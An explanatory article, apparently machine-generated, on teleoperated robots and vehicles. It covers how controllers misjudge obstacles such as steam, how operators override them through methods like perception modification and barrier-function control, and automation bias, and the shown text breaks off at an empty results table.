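# Human override of AI obstacle judgements in teleoperated robots, and automation bias

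## Teleoperated robots and how an obstacle judgement can be wrong

A teleoperated robot is a machine that a person, the remote operator, drives, assists or supervises from a distance, usually through cameras and a wireless link. It may be a mobile robot, a robot arm, a road vehicle or an aircraft. Many teleoperated robots have a controller, an automated system that detects obstacles, predicts collisions and can slow, steer or stop the robot by itself. The controller's obstacle judgement is its decision about whether something is an obstacle the robot must avoid or stop for. The operator can override a wrong judgement, but may fail to do so because of automation bias, which means relying on an automated judgement instead of checking the evidence oneself.

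Le Large, Brecht and colleagues (2025) simulated a typical case in *Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs*. A driverless car on a one-lane road detects a smoking manhole cover, treats it as an obstacle and stops. After 25 seconds it sends a request to a remote operator, who looks at the camera images and the car's map of its surroundings and must decide whether the car may continue. In this case it may, because it can safely drive through the smoke. In a companion run, the car also stops and sends a request after 25 seconds, but the object ahead is a concrete barrier that has fallen off a truck.

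*Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations* (2024) describes a real passenger shuttle on a route where the heating system vents steam at the roadside in winter. The shuttle's cameras and lidar (a laser range sensor) both detected the steam, and the shuttle treated it as an obstacle, stopping until it disappeared.

### From sensor to motion

Engineers usually describe the software of such a vehicle as a chain of sensing, planning and acting. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) describes its modules. A perception module uses sensor data to work out where the vehicle is and groups the readings into objects. A prediction module estimates where those objects will be a moment later. Planning software chooses a behaviour, such as waiting or overtaking, plans a collision-free path for it and sets a speed for each point on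 the path. A control module turns this trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

Perception software commonly stores its results in two forms. An object list holds one entry per object, with its position, size and velocity. An occupancy grid divides the ground into cells and marks which of them contain something. Feiler and Diermeyer, in *The Perception Modification Concept to Free the Path of An Automated Vehicle*, built a simple simulated car that uses both. Its planner draws a straight path ahead, and a collision check looks for occupied cells or listed objects on that path. If it finds any, it lowers the planned speed until the car stops, so one wrong entry on the path, in either form, is enough to stop the car.

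Le Large and colleagues use a more elaborate planner, but an obstacle judgement stops the car there in much the same way. The planner maximises progress along a reference path. Write θ for the distance travelled along that path. At every step k of the plan, the solution must satisfy

θ_k − θ_stop ≤ 0,

so the car may not pass the point θ_stop. An obstacle that blocks the lane puts θ_stop in front of it. Sideways, the planner approximates the car by circles of radius R and keeps its offset e from the reference path between two limits:

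E_right + R ≤ e ≤ E_left − R.

These are hard constraints. The planner cannot check whether the obstacle behind θ_stop is concrete or vapour, so a false entry restricts it as much as a true one.

Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles*, order the ways an operator can intervene by how much of the chain the human replaces. With direct control, the operator works the steering and pedals remotely. With trajectory guidance, the operator does all the perception and planning, and the vehicle only follows the resulting trajectory. With waypoint guidance, the operator clicks points on a map or camera image, and the vehicle plans its own trajectory along them. The operator may instead pick one of several paths that the software has computed. With perception modification, which Feiler and Diermeyer proposed, the operator intervenes earliest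 in the chain, by drawing a polygon on the ground. The software tags every detection inside the polygon as ignored, and the planner treats the area as free.

The effect of an override depends on where in the system the operator intervenes. With waypoint guidance, the vehicle still relies on its own perception, so a false obstacle in its map can still block a path that the operator has clicked straight through it. Feiler and Diermeyer raise this objection to schemes in which the human supplies a path and the vehicle stays responsible for driving it. They argue that planners usually search the whole free space, so if a drivable path exists and the planner finds none, the fault probably lies in perception.

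Records from California partly support that argument. Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements*, cite an analysis of cases in which cars dropped out of automated driving between December 2020 and November 2021. Object detection caused the most, 708 of 2,629, but path planning caused 669. Another analysis, for 2014 to 2020, attributed only 1,320 of 9,511 cases to perception. Brecht and colleagues warn that the shares vary with the method of analysis and the period. Five-year-old figures are also weak evidence about the cars now on the road.

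### Who drives, and when

*Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ground robots on rough terrain, distinguishes direct, safeguarded and shared-control teleoperation from supervised autonomy. It adds that real systems often blend these modes. Remote assistance, a term from road vehicles, belongs in the same list.

In direct driving, the operator sends steering and speed commands and the robot carries them out. The controller may mark hazards on the screen but cannot change the robot's motion. Majstorović and colleagues give an early example from 1997, in which the operator drove with a joystick and the system relied on a camera and ultrasound sensors.

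In safeguarded driving, the operator chooses the route, and the controller checks each command and blocks any it judges hazardous. For example, a robot may stop at the edge of an exclusion zone whatever the joystick position. It does not infer where the operator wanted to go or plan a way around the zone. Whether the operator can force a blocked command through depends on the implementation, according to Feng and colleagues.

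Under shared control, the operator's and the controller's commands jointly determine the robot's motion. In one system that Majstorović and colleagues review, the software computed safe steering within a free corridor and continuously assessed the risk of the operator's steering. The automation gained more authority as the expected risk rose. The developers tested the system in a real vehicle with human operators. Researchers who study road vehicles use "shared control" loosely, and Brecht and colleagues also apply it to a controller that replaces an unsafe command with a safe one.

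In remote assistance, the robot drives itself and the operator helps on request by giving an answer, a path or a correction. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) describes the dialogue for an unclear detection. The operator receives a message and accepts the task, and the vehicle's camera streams open. The screen then shows the question "Can vehicle proceed?" When the operator clicks yes, another window opens for checking the prerequisites.

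Operators have the least to do from minute to minute under supervision, where the robot navigates and a person watches and steps in when something goes wrong. In the field experiments in *Air-Ground Collaboration with SPOMP* (2024), ground robots mostly spent only 1 to 3% of the time under manual control, with about five takeovers per robot in each experiment. Human safety drivers took over at their own discretion to avoid collisions.

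An operator who tells a car that an object is harmless does not fit clearly into these categories. In *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems*, Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues (2021) called the status of such input unclear under J3016, the standard from the engineering body SAE that defines the levels of driving automation. J3016 gives object classification as an example of remote assistance, but it also counts object detection as part of the driving task, and the automated system must perform that whole task itself during remote assistance.

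Shi and colleagues distinguish remote assistance from remote driving by where the vehicle processes the operator's input. Input to the sensing or planning stage is remote assistance, and input to the acting stage is remote driving. The operator's device makes no difference. For example, if a car has stopped for a shadow, the operator could turn a steering wheel to tell the car to go around it, or hold the wheel straight to tell the car to go over it, and the car would still do the driving.

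The terms are clearer here than the question of who decides. Shi and colleagues allow the vehicle to verify, replan or override what a remote assistant sends. They also note that the assistant's input can lead the vehicle to ignore an object it has already detected, which weakens its protection against collisions. They say the operator must then watch continuously, because the vehicle is outside the conditions it was designed for. An operator who clears a false obstacle therefore takes over some of the controller's work as well as its decision.

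### False obstacles and missed obstacles

A false obstacle is something the controller treats as an obstacle although the robot could safely pass it. Sometimes nothing is there, as when a radar reflection produces a phantom object. Real objects that don't block the robot are more awkward. Feiler and Diermeyer list packaging, small branches and steaming gully covers. Feng and colleagues add bushes, which software that uses only geometry may classify as obstacles because of the sudden change in height.

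A missed obstacle is a real one that the controller does not detect or wrongly dismisses. The shuttle that waited for steam also detected a fallen traffic cone and braked in time. The cone then apparently lay in a blind spot of the detection system, and the shuttle moved off again and crushed it. In the SPOMP experiments, kerbs were the most common reason for a takeover, especially when a robot approached from the upper side, where it had difficulty telling the drop from a mild downward slope.

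Designers can reduce one of these errors by accepting more of the other. A detector gives each candidate object a confidence score, and the designer sets the threshold at which a candidate counts as an obstacle. Lowering the threshold makes the detector overlook fewer objects but report more false obstacles. Feiler and Diermeyer conclude that false obstacles will persist because overlooking an object can cause a crash, so designers will set the threshold low. Better sensors and algorithms can reduce both errors, but the designer of any given detector still has to choose between them.

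Some disagreements involve no error. Feng and colleagues note that a step of known height may be negligible for one robot and impassable for another, and that operators differ in the risk they accept. The table below assumes that someone could establish the truth afterwards.

| What is really there | Controller's judgement | Operator accepts it | Operator overrides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Obstacle | Correct stop | Wrong override to proceed: collision |
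| Obstacle | No obstacle (missed obstacle) | Uncorrected miss: collision | Correct override to avoid: collision averted |
| No obstacle | Obstacle (false obstacle) | Needless stop | Correct override to proceed: trip resumes |
| No obstacle | No obstacle | Normal travel | Wrong override to avoid: needless stop or detour |

"Collision" here means that the robot is on course to hit something, though a late correction may still prevent the impact. An override to proceed tells the robot to continue even though the controller reports an obstacle, and an override to avoid stops or steers the robot even though the controller reports none.

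The consequences of deferring to a mistaken controller are very unequal. If the controller has missed an obstacle, the robot hits the obstacle, whereas if it has detected one that isn't there, the operator loses time and, in a passenger vehicle, strands the people inside. A needless stop can also be dangerous, for example when a vehicle brakes suddenly in front of other traffic. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for perception software, treats both false and missed detections as potentially hazardous when they occur close to the vehicle.

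The same inequality holds for overrides. Wrongly stopping the robot usually causes a delay, while wrongly sending it on causes a collision that the controller would have prevented. Moving when the way is blocked does the greater harm, whether the operator or the controller made the mistake, so an override to proceed needs better evidence than an override to avoid. It is also harder to establish afterwards whether an override to avoid was necessary. A supervisor who takes the controls before a kerb seldom finds out whether the robot would have coped, and the SPOMP operators sometimes intervened only out of caution.

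### Compliance, reliance and bias

Research on alarms distinguishes compliance from reliance. Compliance is responding to an alarm as intended when it sounds, as when an operator stops the robot because the controller reports an obstacle in a corridor. Reliance is assuming that all is well while the alarm is silent, as when an operator backs a robot through a doorway without looking at the rear camera because no warning has come. Both can be sensible, since nobody can check everything and a good alarm reduces how much people need to check.

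Automation bias occurs when an operator relies on an automated judgement instead of making a check they could have made. It can cause an omission error, in which the operator fails to act on a problem because the automation did not report it. For example, a kerb is plainly visible in the camera picture, but the controller has classed it as a gentle slope, and the operator lets the robot drive over the edge because no alarm has sounded. Automation bias can also cause a commission error, in which the operator follows a wrong automated judgement despite available evidence against it. For example, the operator of a stopped car sees thin steam and clear road behind it, but leaves the car standing because the screen shows an obstacle.

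An operator's mistake counts as automation bias only if the operator had access to evidence that the controller was wrong. If a fallen cone lies outside every camera view and beyond the controller's detection range, an operator who lets the vehicle keep moving has made a different kind of mistake, which watching the screen more closely would not have prevented.

### Final authority

Final authority is the power to decide the robot's motion when the operator and controller disagree. One view is that the controller should have it and be able to block any command it predicts will end in a collision, because the operator works from a delayed and partial picture. Another is that the operator should have it, because a person can recognise steam and free a robot that has stopped after mistaking it for an obstacle. A third is that neither should have it permanently, and that control should be blended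 or pass between them depending on the risk, the quality of the evidence and the time left to act.

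## The case for letting the controller block the operator

The argument for giving the controller final authority is that a remote operator sees poorly and late. Operators struggle to judge an obstacle's position and speed on a monitor, particularly near the edge of the picture. The picture is also out of date. In *Active Safety System for Semi-Autonomous Teleoperated Vehicles*, Saparia, Schimpe and Ferranti (2021) distinguish the time a camera image takes to reach the operator's screen from the time a steering or pedal command takes to reach the vehicle. These delays add up, and one of the paper's simulations used a total of 500 milliseconds.

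If an object appears 3 m ahead of a robot moving at 2 m/s, the robot will hit it in 1.5 seconds. With a total delay of half a second, the operator has one second to notice the object, recognise it and act, less the time the robot needs to brake. The controller has no time to prompt the operator and wait for a reply. It can act sooner because it runs on the robot and reads the sensors directly.

Operators can also overlook things in plain view. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Relative-Velocity Steering for Safe Robotic Manipulator Teleoperation in Dynamic Environments*, argue that an operator concentrating on a task with a robot arm may not notice in time that something has moved into the workspace.

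A controller that can block commands will sometimes stop the robot unnecessarily, but that is usually the less serious mistake, and the operator still does most of the driving. Takayama, Marder-Eppstein and colleagues, in *Assisted Driving of a Mobile Remote Presence System* (2011), built such a system for a wheeled robot that carries a screen and camera around an office for an absent colleague. They had noticed that many remote drivers felt embarrassed when the robot bumped into things in front of their co-workers, but did not necessarily want a fully autonomous system to take over.

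### Predictive control

Model predictive control tests commands on a model of the robot before the robot carries them out. Saparia and colleagues apply it to a simulated car whose operator sends a steering angle δ_ref and a speed v_ref. Every 50 milliseconds the controller repeats these steps:

1. It reads the car's position, heading, steering angle and speed.
2. Using a simple model of how the car moves, it predicts where a sequence of steering and acceleration commands would take the car over the next N time steps.
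3. It rejects sequences that bring the car inside an obstacle or the margin around it at any of those steps.
4. Among the remaining sequences, it looks for the one closest to what the operator commanded.
5. It carries out the first command of that sequence, discards the rest and starts again with new measurements.

The controller measures closeness by adding up squared differences over the predicted steps:

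J = Σ_k [ W_δ (δ_ref − δ_k)² + W_v (v_ref − v_k)² ].

The weights W_δ and W_v determine how much a change in steering counts compared with a change in speed. If the road is clear, the operator's commands give J = 0 and the controller leaves them unchanged. Saparia and colleagues add another cost that rises as the car nears an obstacle, so the correction begins before the car reaches the margin.

The test was an overtaking manoeuvre at 3 m/s. A parked car blocked the operator's path, and another vehicle was approaching in the opposite lane. The controller braked for the oncoming vehicle, waited until the lane was free and then steered around the parked car. A comparison controller that could steer but not brake drove into the oncoming vehicle. A program, not a person, acted as the operator, following a preset path at preset speeds.

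da Silva, Godoy and colleagues (2026), in *From Perception to Assistance*, use a version of the method on an arm mounted on a four-legged robot. Fifty times a second, their controller generates 400 candidate motions, each covering about the next half second. It averages them, giving more weight to those that follow the operator's command and avoid collisions. In one trial the operator deliberately moved the commanded position 6 cm into a traffic cone, and the robot's hand stayed at least 18 cm away. That distance runs to a reference point on the hand, so the gap between the two surfaces was smaller.

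### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function limits how quickly the robot may use up its remaining clearance. Write h for the distance to the obstacle minus the safety margin. The rule is that h may not shrink faster than a fixed proportion α of its current value:

dh/dt ≥ −αh.

When the robot drives straight at a stationary obstacle, h shrinks at the robot's speed v, so the rule becomes a speed limit:

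v ≤ αh.

Take the robot from the earlier example, which is 3 m from an obstacle when the operator commands 2 m/s. With a margin of 0.5 m, h is 2.5 m. If α is 0.5 per second, the highest permitted speed is 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 m/s, and the controller sends that to the motors in place of the operator's 2 m/s. As the robot advances, h falls and so does the limit. If the operator keeps commanding 2 m/s, the clearance follows h = 2.5e^(−0.5t):

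| Time | Distance to obstacle | Clearance h | Permitted speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 3.00 m | 2.50 m | 1.25 m/s |
| 2 s | 1.42 m | 0.92 m | 0.46 m/s |
| 4 s | 0.84 m | 0.34 m | 0.17 m/s |
| 6 s | 0.62 m | 0.12 m | 0.06 m/s |
| 10 s | 0.52 m | 0.02 m | 0.01 m/s |

α determines how early the controller starts to slow the robot. At 0.5 per second, a robot travelling at 2 m/s begins to slow 4.5 m from the obstacle, because that is where αh equals 2. At 2 per second, it keeps its full speed until it is 1.5 m away, but then has to brake at 4 m/s² instead of 1 m/s². The designer has to choose an α that the brakes can follow. The example also assumes that the robot can drop from 2 to 1.25 m/s instantly, which no real robot can do if the obstacle appears suddenly.

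Designers often combine the two methods. Sambhus, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance*, put a barrier rule inside a predictive controller for a four-legged robot. Their rule works in discrete steps:

h(t+1) − h(t) ≥ −γh(t).

With γ = 0.1 and steps of 0.1 seconds, the robot may use at most a tenth of its clearance per step, which corresponds to an α of about 1 per second. Looking ahead helps because a barrier rule alone applies only to the next moment, so it can stop a robot in front of a wall but does not find a way around it.

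Both methods are less strict in practice than their equations suggest. Sometimes no command satisfies every constraint, for instance when the robot is already inside the safety margin. The controllers of Saparia and Sambhus may then break a constraint, with a high penalty in the optimisation, because otherwise they would have no command to send. Sambhus and colleagues therefore do not claim an unconditional guarantee against collisions. They also tried strict constraints in simulation. Inside the safety margin, the software still returned commands that violated them in about 60% of steps, because it had to stop calculating after 20 iterations.

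Moving obstacles are harder to avoid. If an obstacle approaches at speed w, the limit becomes v ≤ αh − w. In the example above, the robot would have to back away at 0.25 m/s from an object approaching at 1.5 m/s. Hu and colleagues tested several methods on a simulated arm by launching a ball at it at between 0.5 and 3.5 m/s, with 1,000 random scenarios for each sensing delay. A barrier-function controller avoided 76.2% of collisions with no delay and 71.9% with a delay of 150 milliseconds. Their own method, which turns the arm's direction of motion relative to the obstacle without reducing the relative speed, avoided 82.7% and 80.1%. A method that only slowed the arm avoided about 72% with or without the delay. They did not run the arm without avoidance, so it is unclear how many balls would have missed anyway. The simulated arm also followed a preplanned motion instead of an operator's commands.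 A person operated the real arm in a later demonstration, but that was not a user study.

### In front of a false obstacle

The speed limit depends only on h, not on the operator's command, and the controller calculates h from whatever its perception software reports. The figures in the table would be the same if the obstacle in the example were a cloud of steam. The robot would creep towards a point half a metre short of the steam and never pass it, however hard or long the operator pushed the joystick.

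A predictive controller might steer around the steam if there is room. On a one-lane road there is no room, so the car waits, as in the manhole case that Le Large and colleagues simulated. The main objection to letting the controller block the operator is that the operator cannot override its perception errors. A controller that is better at preventing collisions with real obstacles also holds the robot more reliably in front of false ones.

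Robot arms have a version of this problem even when perception works, because an arm has to touch its target. da Silva and colleagues note that if the target stays in the obstacle map, the controller treats it as an obstacle and keeps the arm away from it. In their system, the operator names the target in ordinary words, such as "wheel valve", and software finds it in the camera images and continuously removes it from the map. As a second precaution, the controller clears a box around the target at every map update. The system therefore relies on the operator to specify which object the arm may touch.

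The operator may also not understand why the robot has stopped. Hu and colleagues point out that someone who sees an arm stall may suspect a lost connection or broken hardware, and respond with abnormal joystick movements that increase the risk of a collision. They use this to argue for controllers that keep the arm moving, but did not test it on operators.

### Studies with human operators

Takayama and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that blocking prevents collisions. Their software simulates each command before the robot carries it out. If it predicts a collision, it looks for a collision-free command within 20 degrees of the operator's. If it finds none, the robot doesn't move.

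Twenty-four adults who had never driven the robot steered it from home or work around an obstacle course of tables, chairs and whiteboards. Each drove the course once with assistance and once without, and half started with assistance. With assistance, they hit about 69% fewer obstacles on average (1.08 compared with 3.46) but took longer (199.4 seconds compared with 135.0).

Part of the extra time came from stalls, in which the software detected an obstacle and stopped the robot from moving. Participants had 30 seconds to free it, after which the experimenter moved it by hand. Takayama and colleagues calculated an adjusted time by subtracting 30 seconds for each stall. This reduced the average difference from 64.38 to 38.13 seconds, so assisted drivers were still slower. The reduction implies 21 stalls in 24 assisted runs. Many remote robots have nobody nearby to free them, so stalling this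 often would be a serious problem outside a laboratory. However, Takayama and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Crandall and Goodrich in which operators were about 35% more efficient with shared control than with direct control.

In a second analysis, which added the participants' spatial ability, gaming experience and sense of control over events, Takayama and colleagues found that assistance had no significant effect on either collisions or time. This weakens the result less than it may appear to, because every participant drove in both modes, so differences between people cannot explain why the same people hit fewer obstacles with assistance. But the study is small and covers only beginners on one course.

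Driving with a controller that can only brake differs from driving with one that can also steer. In *Uncoupled Shared Control Designs for Teleoperation of Highly-Automated Vehicles*, Schimpe (2023) had 32 people drive a 1:10-scale vehicle around a circuit of about 30 m with foam cubes as obstacles. They drove for five minutes in each of three modes: direct control, a controller that could correct their speed, and one that could also correct their steering. Their score was the distance driven, minus 30 m for every collision or departure from the track. Schimpe delayed the video, the feedback and the operator's commands by up to 180 milliseconds, but the controller received its obstacle data on the vehicle without that delay.

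In one participant's recordings, the speed controller slowed the vehicle sharply after about 95 seconds and stopped it at 120 seconds. When the controller could also steer, it mostly corrected the steering and never stopped the vehicle. These are single drives on a course that Schimpe made difficult to provoke mistakes, so they do not indicate how often a controller would intervene in ordinary driving.

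Sambhus and colleagues found no significant safety benefit in their study of the four-legged robot. Ten people each steered it among ten cylindrical obstacles, twice by hand and twice with assistance. Nobody hit anything in either mode. The smallest distance to an obstacle averaged 0.44 m with assistance and 0.45 m without (p = 0.71), and the time spent inside the safety distance did not differ significantly. Assistance did reduce the participants' work. They moved the joystick for 42% of the trial with assistance and 88% without, and took about as long to finish in both modes.

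The study was a weak test of blocking, though. Participants stood beside the course with a clear view of the robot, so they had neither the poor view nor the delayed video on which the case for controller authority depends. Without any collisions in manual driving, the controller also had none to prevent. It did not have final authority either, because the robot carried out a weighted average of the two commands:

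u = λu_robot + (1 − λ)u_human.

The weight λ was 0.3 but fell to 0.1 whenever the participant moved the joystick. If the participant then commanded 0.4 m/s forwards and the controller commanded a stop, the robot would still move at 0.36 m/s.

Each participant also drove a trial in which Sambhus and colleagues had added ropes that the robot's lidar could not detect. The controller could not block commands because of them, so the participants had to avoid the ropes themselves. They completed these trials without a collision too, but they could see the ropes directly, and a remote operator with a narrow camera view might not see them.

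The same controller made a clear difference in simulation, where manual driving did go wrong. Sambhus and colleagues replaced the human with a program whose commands ranged from nearly random to nearly optimal by its own short-sighted standard. The most consistent version, which planned only one step ahead, came within the safety distance in all ten manual trials but in none of the ten assisted ones. The most erratic version reached the target in five of ten manual trials and in all ten assisted ones. These results suggest that blocking helps most when the operator is poor, but they come from an artificial operator.

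Assistance can also cause collisions if the controller checks for safety too early. Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* that averaging two safe commands can produce an unsafe one. If the operator steers an arm to the left of a post and the software steers it to the right, the average leads into the post. They therefore apply the barrier rule after combining the commands, when the controller calculates the joint angles.

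Ten participants used a simulated arm in virtual reality to put three cubes in a basket in a cluttered space. The controller either ignored obstacles, penalised closeness to them, or applied the barrier rule. Participants tried each version with and without software that guided the arm towards the cubes, making six modes. In the two versions without the barrier rule, guidance increased collisions. The barrier rule reduced collisions among the guided modes, but participants had the fewest collisions with the barrier rule and no guidance. That mode is the closest to a controller that leaves the task to the operator and only blocks unsafe commands.

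Guler and colleagues had few participants, so they do not claim that collisions differed significantly between individual modes. The experiment did not test how the barrier rule performs when perception fails, because the controller worked from a model of the simulated obstacles and did not have to detect them with sensors. One group of participants preferred no assistance, and another preferred guidance combined with the barrier rule.

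da Silva and colleagues ran a smaller test on a real arm, in which an operator made five attempts at each of two tasks per mode. Without assistance, the operator succeeded at turning a valve in none of five attempts and at moving a drill in one of five. Collision avoidance raised this to two of five for each task and eliminated contact with the surroundings, but most attempts still failed because the operator could not align the gripper. With guidance towards the target as well, every attempt succeeded. Preventing collisions was therefore only part of what the operator needed. A second person also completed the tasks with the full system, but two operators are too few for general conclusions.

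### Limiting the controller's authority

Supporters of controller authority can reply to the main objection by restricting how far the controller may depart from the operator's command. Saparia and colleagues do this for steering. At every predicted step, the difference between the controller's steering angle and the operator's must stay within a fixed range:

δ_dev,min ≤ δ_k − δ_ref ≤ δ_dev,max.

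The controller can exceed the range, but the optimisation penalises this heavily. In the overtaking test, its steering stayed close to the operator's and soon returned to it, while the comparison controller, which had no such limit, steered far from the operator's input.

Saparia and colleagues also designed a display to prepare the operator for these corrections. A green cone over the video shows everywhere the vehicle could go within the controller's steering limits, and white tracks show the path the controller currently plans. They expect this to prevent surprises and increase trust, but they did not test it with people. Their simulation assumed that the display would work, and represented its effect by moving the simulated operator's steering a quarter of the way towards the vehicle's actual steering angle.

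The steering limit is most useful when the controller has missed an obstacle. If the controller swerves to avoid a parked car, it may steer into something it has not detected, and the limit keeps the vehicle closer to a path that the operator has chosen and can see. The limit does little about false obstacles, because Saparia and colleagues place no comparable limit on changes in speed, so the controller can still stop the vehicle.

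The weights even favour braking over steering. In the overtaking test, the steering weight W_δ was 1,000 and the speed weight W_v was 1. Changing the wheel angle by 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, adds 1,000 × 0.1² = 10 to the cost function at each step, while stopping a car whose operator wants 3 m/s adds only 3² = 9. A car that meets steam on an open road may therefore stop when a modest steering change would have taken it past.

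Other systems make the controller's authority adjustable. In 2010 Anderson and colleagues at MIT published a method that combines the driver's steering with the automation's, using weights that depend on a measure of the threat. Saparia and colleagues object that this measure is difficult to tune and that the MIT group demonstrated the method only for steering. The method also helps little with a false obstacle if the measure treats the obstacle as real, because the measured threat would then rise as the vehicle approached. Takayama and colleagues give the driver a checkbox that turns the assistance off, and recommend using the assistance where avoiding contact matters more than speed, such as in a crowded room. Turning it off lets a robot that has stopped for a false obstacle move again, but also removes its protection against the real obstacles nearby.

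Reducing the controller's authority enough to let the operator drive through steam also lets the operator drive into concrete at the same place, because the reduction does not help the controller tell the two apart. To get past the steam without losing protection from real obstacles, the operator has to correct the controller's information about that particular obstacle, which perception modification allows.

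## The case for letting the operator overrule the controller

A person watching a camera feed can often tell what an object is and whether the robot may touch it. They can see steam thin out to reveal the road behind it, a plastic bag lift in the wind, or tall grass bend, but an occupancy grid doesn't record any of this. The operator of a robot arm also knows which contact is intended.

The argument for giving the operator final authority is strongest once the robot has stopped, because delay, one of the main reasons for letting the controller act alone, then matters much less. The operator of a stationary car can spend half a minute on a decision that the controller of a moving car has to make in a fraction of a second.

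The controller may also never change its judgement. Steam can clear, as it did for the shuttle, but a bush will stay where it is and the same detector will keep reporting it. Brecht and colleagues note that a driverless vehicle has to reach a safe stopped state before its automation disengages, and cannot continue its trip from that state by itself. If nobody can overrule the controller remotely, somebody has to go and move the vehicle. Better detectors would make such stops rarer but would not end them.

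An override gives the operator the final decision on whether a particular detection matters, while the controller can keep planning the path, steering and watching for everything else. The operator therefore doesn't need to be a better driver than the controller.

### Perception modification

Feiler and Diermeyer designed perception modification around this division of work. During remote assistance, the car sends its perception results through an extra module, and the operator can use this module to remove a detection before it reaches the planner. The procedure is as follows:

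1. The planner finds no drivable path. The car stops and requests help over the mobile network.
2. The car sends its video, object list and occupancy grid, together with its current path and the manoeuvre it is meant to carry out.
3. The operator's screen combines these in a 3D scene. The camera pictures surround a model of the car, with detected objects as blue boxes, occupied grid cells as red rectangles, lidar reflections as red points and the path as white lines.
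4. The operator compares the detections with the video and decides whether the car can ignore the one in its way. If a blind spot or another object hides part of the area, the operator should not use this method.
5. The operator clicks points on the ground to draw a polygon around the detection.
6. The module tags every detection inside the polygon as ignored, and the planner calculates a new path. The screen shows the path and the affected detections, but the car stays where it is. Feiler and Diermeyer call this planning mode.
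7. The operator approves the path by pressing a key, which switches the car to driving mode.
8. The operator watches the marked area while the car drives, and withdraws the polygon if the area is no longer drivable.

If O is the set of all detections and P is the polygon, the planner receives

O′ = {o ∈ O : o lies outside P}.

A barrier function like the one in the previous section would then use O′, so the speed limit v ≤ αh would no longer apply to the steam inside P but would still apply to a parked car beside it.

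The polygon marks a place, so the module would apparently also ignore a pedestrian who stepped into it after the operator's approval. Feiler and Diermeyer therefore make the operator responsible for everything inside the polygon and the car responsible for everything outside it.

Feiler and Diermeyer tested the method in a driving simulator with five cases. In the first three, the false obstacle was in the object list, the grid, or both. In the fourth, it was in the grid 1 m in front of a real object, so a polygon drawn slightly too large could have removed both. In the fifth, the car had correctly stopped for a real object. They report that operators could release the car after the needless stops and recognised when a stop was correct. They do not say how many people took part or how often anyone made a mistake, so the tests show only that the method can work.

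The simulation also left out the network delay. Feiler and Diermeyer estimate that sending the perception data to the operator and back would add at least 45 to 59 milliseconds. The delay affects only the operator's supervision, because the car's own software runs on board. They did not cover errors in the car's stored map, which can also show an obstacle that does not exist.

Operators of robot arms have had a similar tool for longer. Feiler and Diermeyer cite a 2011 system by Pitzer and colleagues in which the robot prompted the operator for help when it could not find an object it had to pick up. The operator selected the object on a monitor, and the robot picked it up without further help.

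An operator could also use the same interface to add obstacles that the detector missed. As Majstorović and colleagues describe it, the vehicle can classify the marked area as either free space or an obstacle. Brecht and colleagues suggest that operators might also correct other information, such as the map, the drivable space or the predicted movement of an object. Kerbl and Diermeyer (2026) extended perception modification and presented a proof of concept in *How to Assist the Perception of Automated Vehicles Remotely*.

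### Changing the planner's limits

An operator can also release a car without deleting anything from its map. In simulations by Le Large and colleagues, the operator changed the limits of the area where the planner could look for a path. In the manhole case, this meant moving θ_stop, the point the car may not pass, from in front of the smoke to beyond it.

Le Large and colleagues built this into an arbitration graph, a program that selects one driving behaviour at a time from a structured set. Each behaviour has one condition for starting and another for continuing. They added teleoperation as the highest-priority behaviour. It becomes available after the car has stood still for 25 seconds and continues until the operator ends it, so the car cannot return to automated driving without the operator's consent.

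| Time | Event in the manhole simulation |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The car is following its lane |
| 6 s | The car stops in front of the smoke |
| 31 s | The car requests a remote operator |
| 57 s | The operator sends the new θ_stop, and the planner then proposes a path through the smoke |
| 61 s | The operator approves the path, and the car carries it out |
| 78 s | The operator hands control back to the automation |

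The car therefore waited 55 seconds for permission to move. It waited 25 seconds before asking for help, and the operator then took 30 seconds to assess the scene, change the limit and check the proposal. A shorter wait before asking would save some of this time but cause unnecessary requests at traffic lights and in traffic jams, where Le Large and colleagues suggest a longer wait.

The planner calculated the path and held the car still until the operator approved it. If the operator rejected a path, they had to change the limits again and wait for the planner to propose another. During the drive, the operator watched the car and could stop it at any time.

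The controller correctly judged the concrete barrier to be an obstacle, and the operator left θ_stop unchanged. Solid markings on both sides prevented a lane change, so the operator overruled the lane boundary by drawing a polygon over the shoulder to the right of the lane. The software added this area to the space between the planner's sideways limits, E_left and E_right. The planner then proposed a path around the barrier, and the operator approved it and handed back control once the car had returned to its lane.

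The two runs show how much depends on the operator choosing the right correction. If the operator had moved θ_stop beyond the barrier, the planner would presumably have proposed a path through the concrete, and the operator's approval would have been the last check before a collision. Le Large and colleagues demonstrated one successful run of each scenario in simulation. Their timings illustrate the process but don't measure how quickly or accurately operators would carry it out.

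Majstorović and Diermeyer describe a related method in *Dynamic Collaborative Path Planning for Remote Assistance of Highly-Automated Vehicles* (2023). The vehicle looks for paths that need an exception to its usual limits, such as crossing a solid line or using a bus lane, parking area, pavement or unpaved ground. The screen shows the operator the possible paths and the exceptions they require. In a simulation, the vehicle suggested a way around a stationary obstacle. The method avoids the risk of declaring a real obstacle harmless, because the vehicle still treats it as an obstacle. However, it wouldn't help in a narrow street full of steam, where there is no space to drive around.

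### Studies and expert ratings

In *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, Nick, Käppler and Deml of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology compared perception modification with two other kinds of remote assistance. Eighteen people aged 19 to 35 watched recordings of six traffic situations in which a car needed help, and responded to each situation with all three methods, using a pen on a touchscreen. For perception modification, they pressed one of three buttons to classify the obstacle as "free", "static object" or "dynamic object". For trajectory guidance, they drew a path, and for waypoint guidance, they tapped points along one.

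| Average result | Perception modification | Trajectory guidance | Waypoints |
|---|---|---|---|
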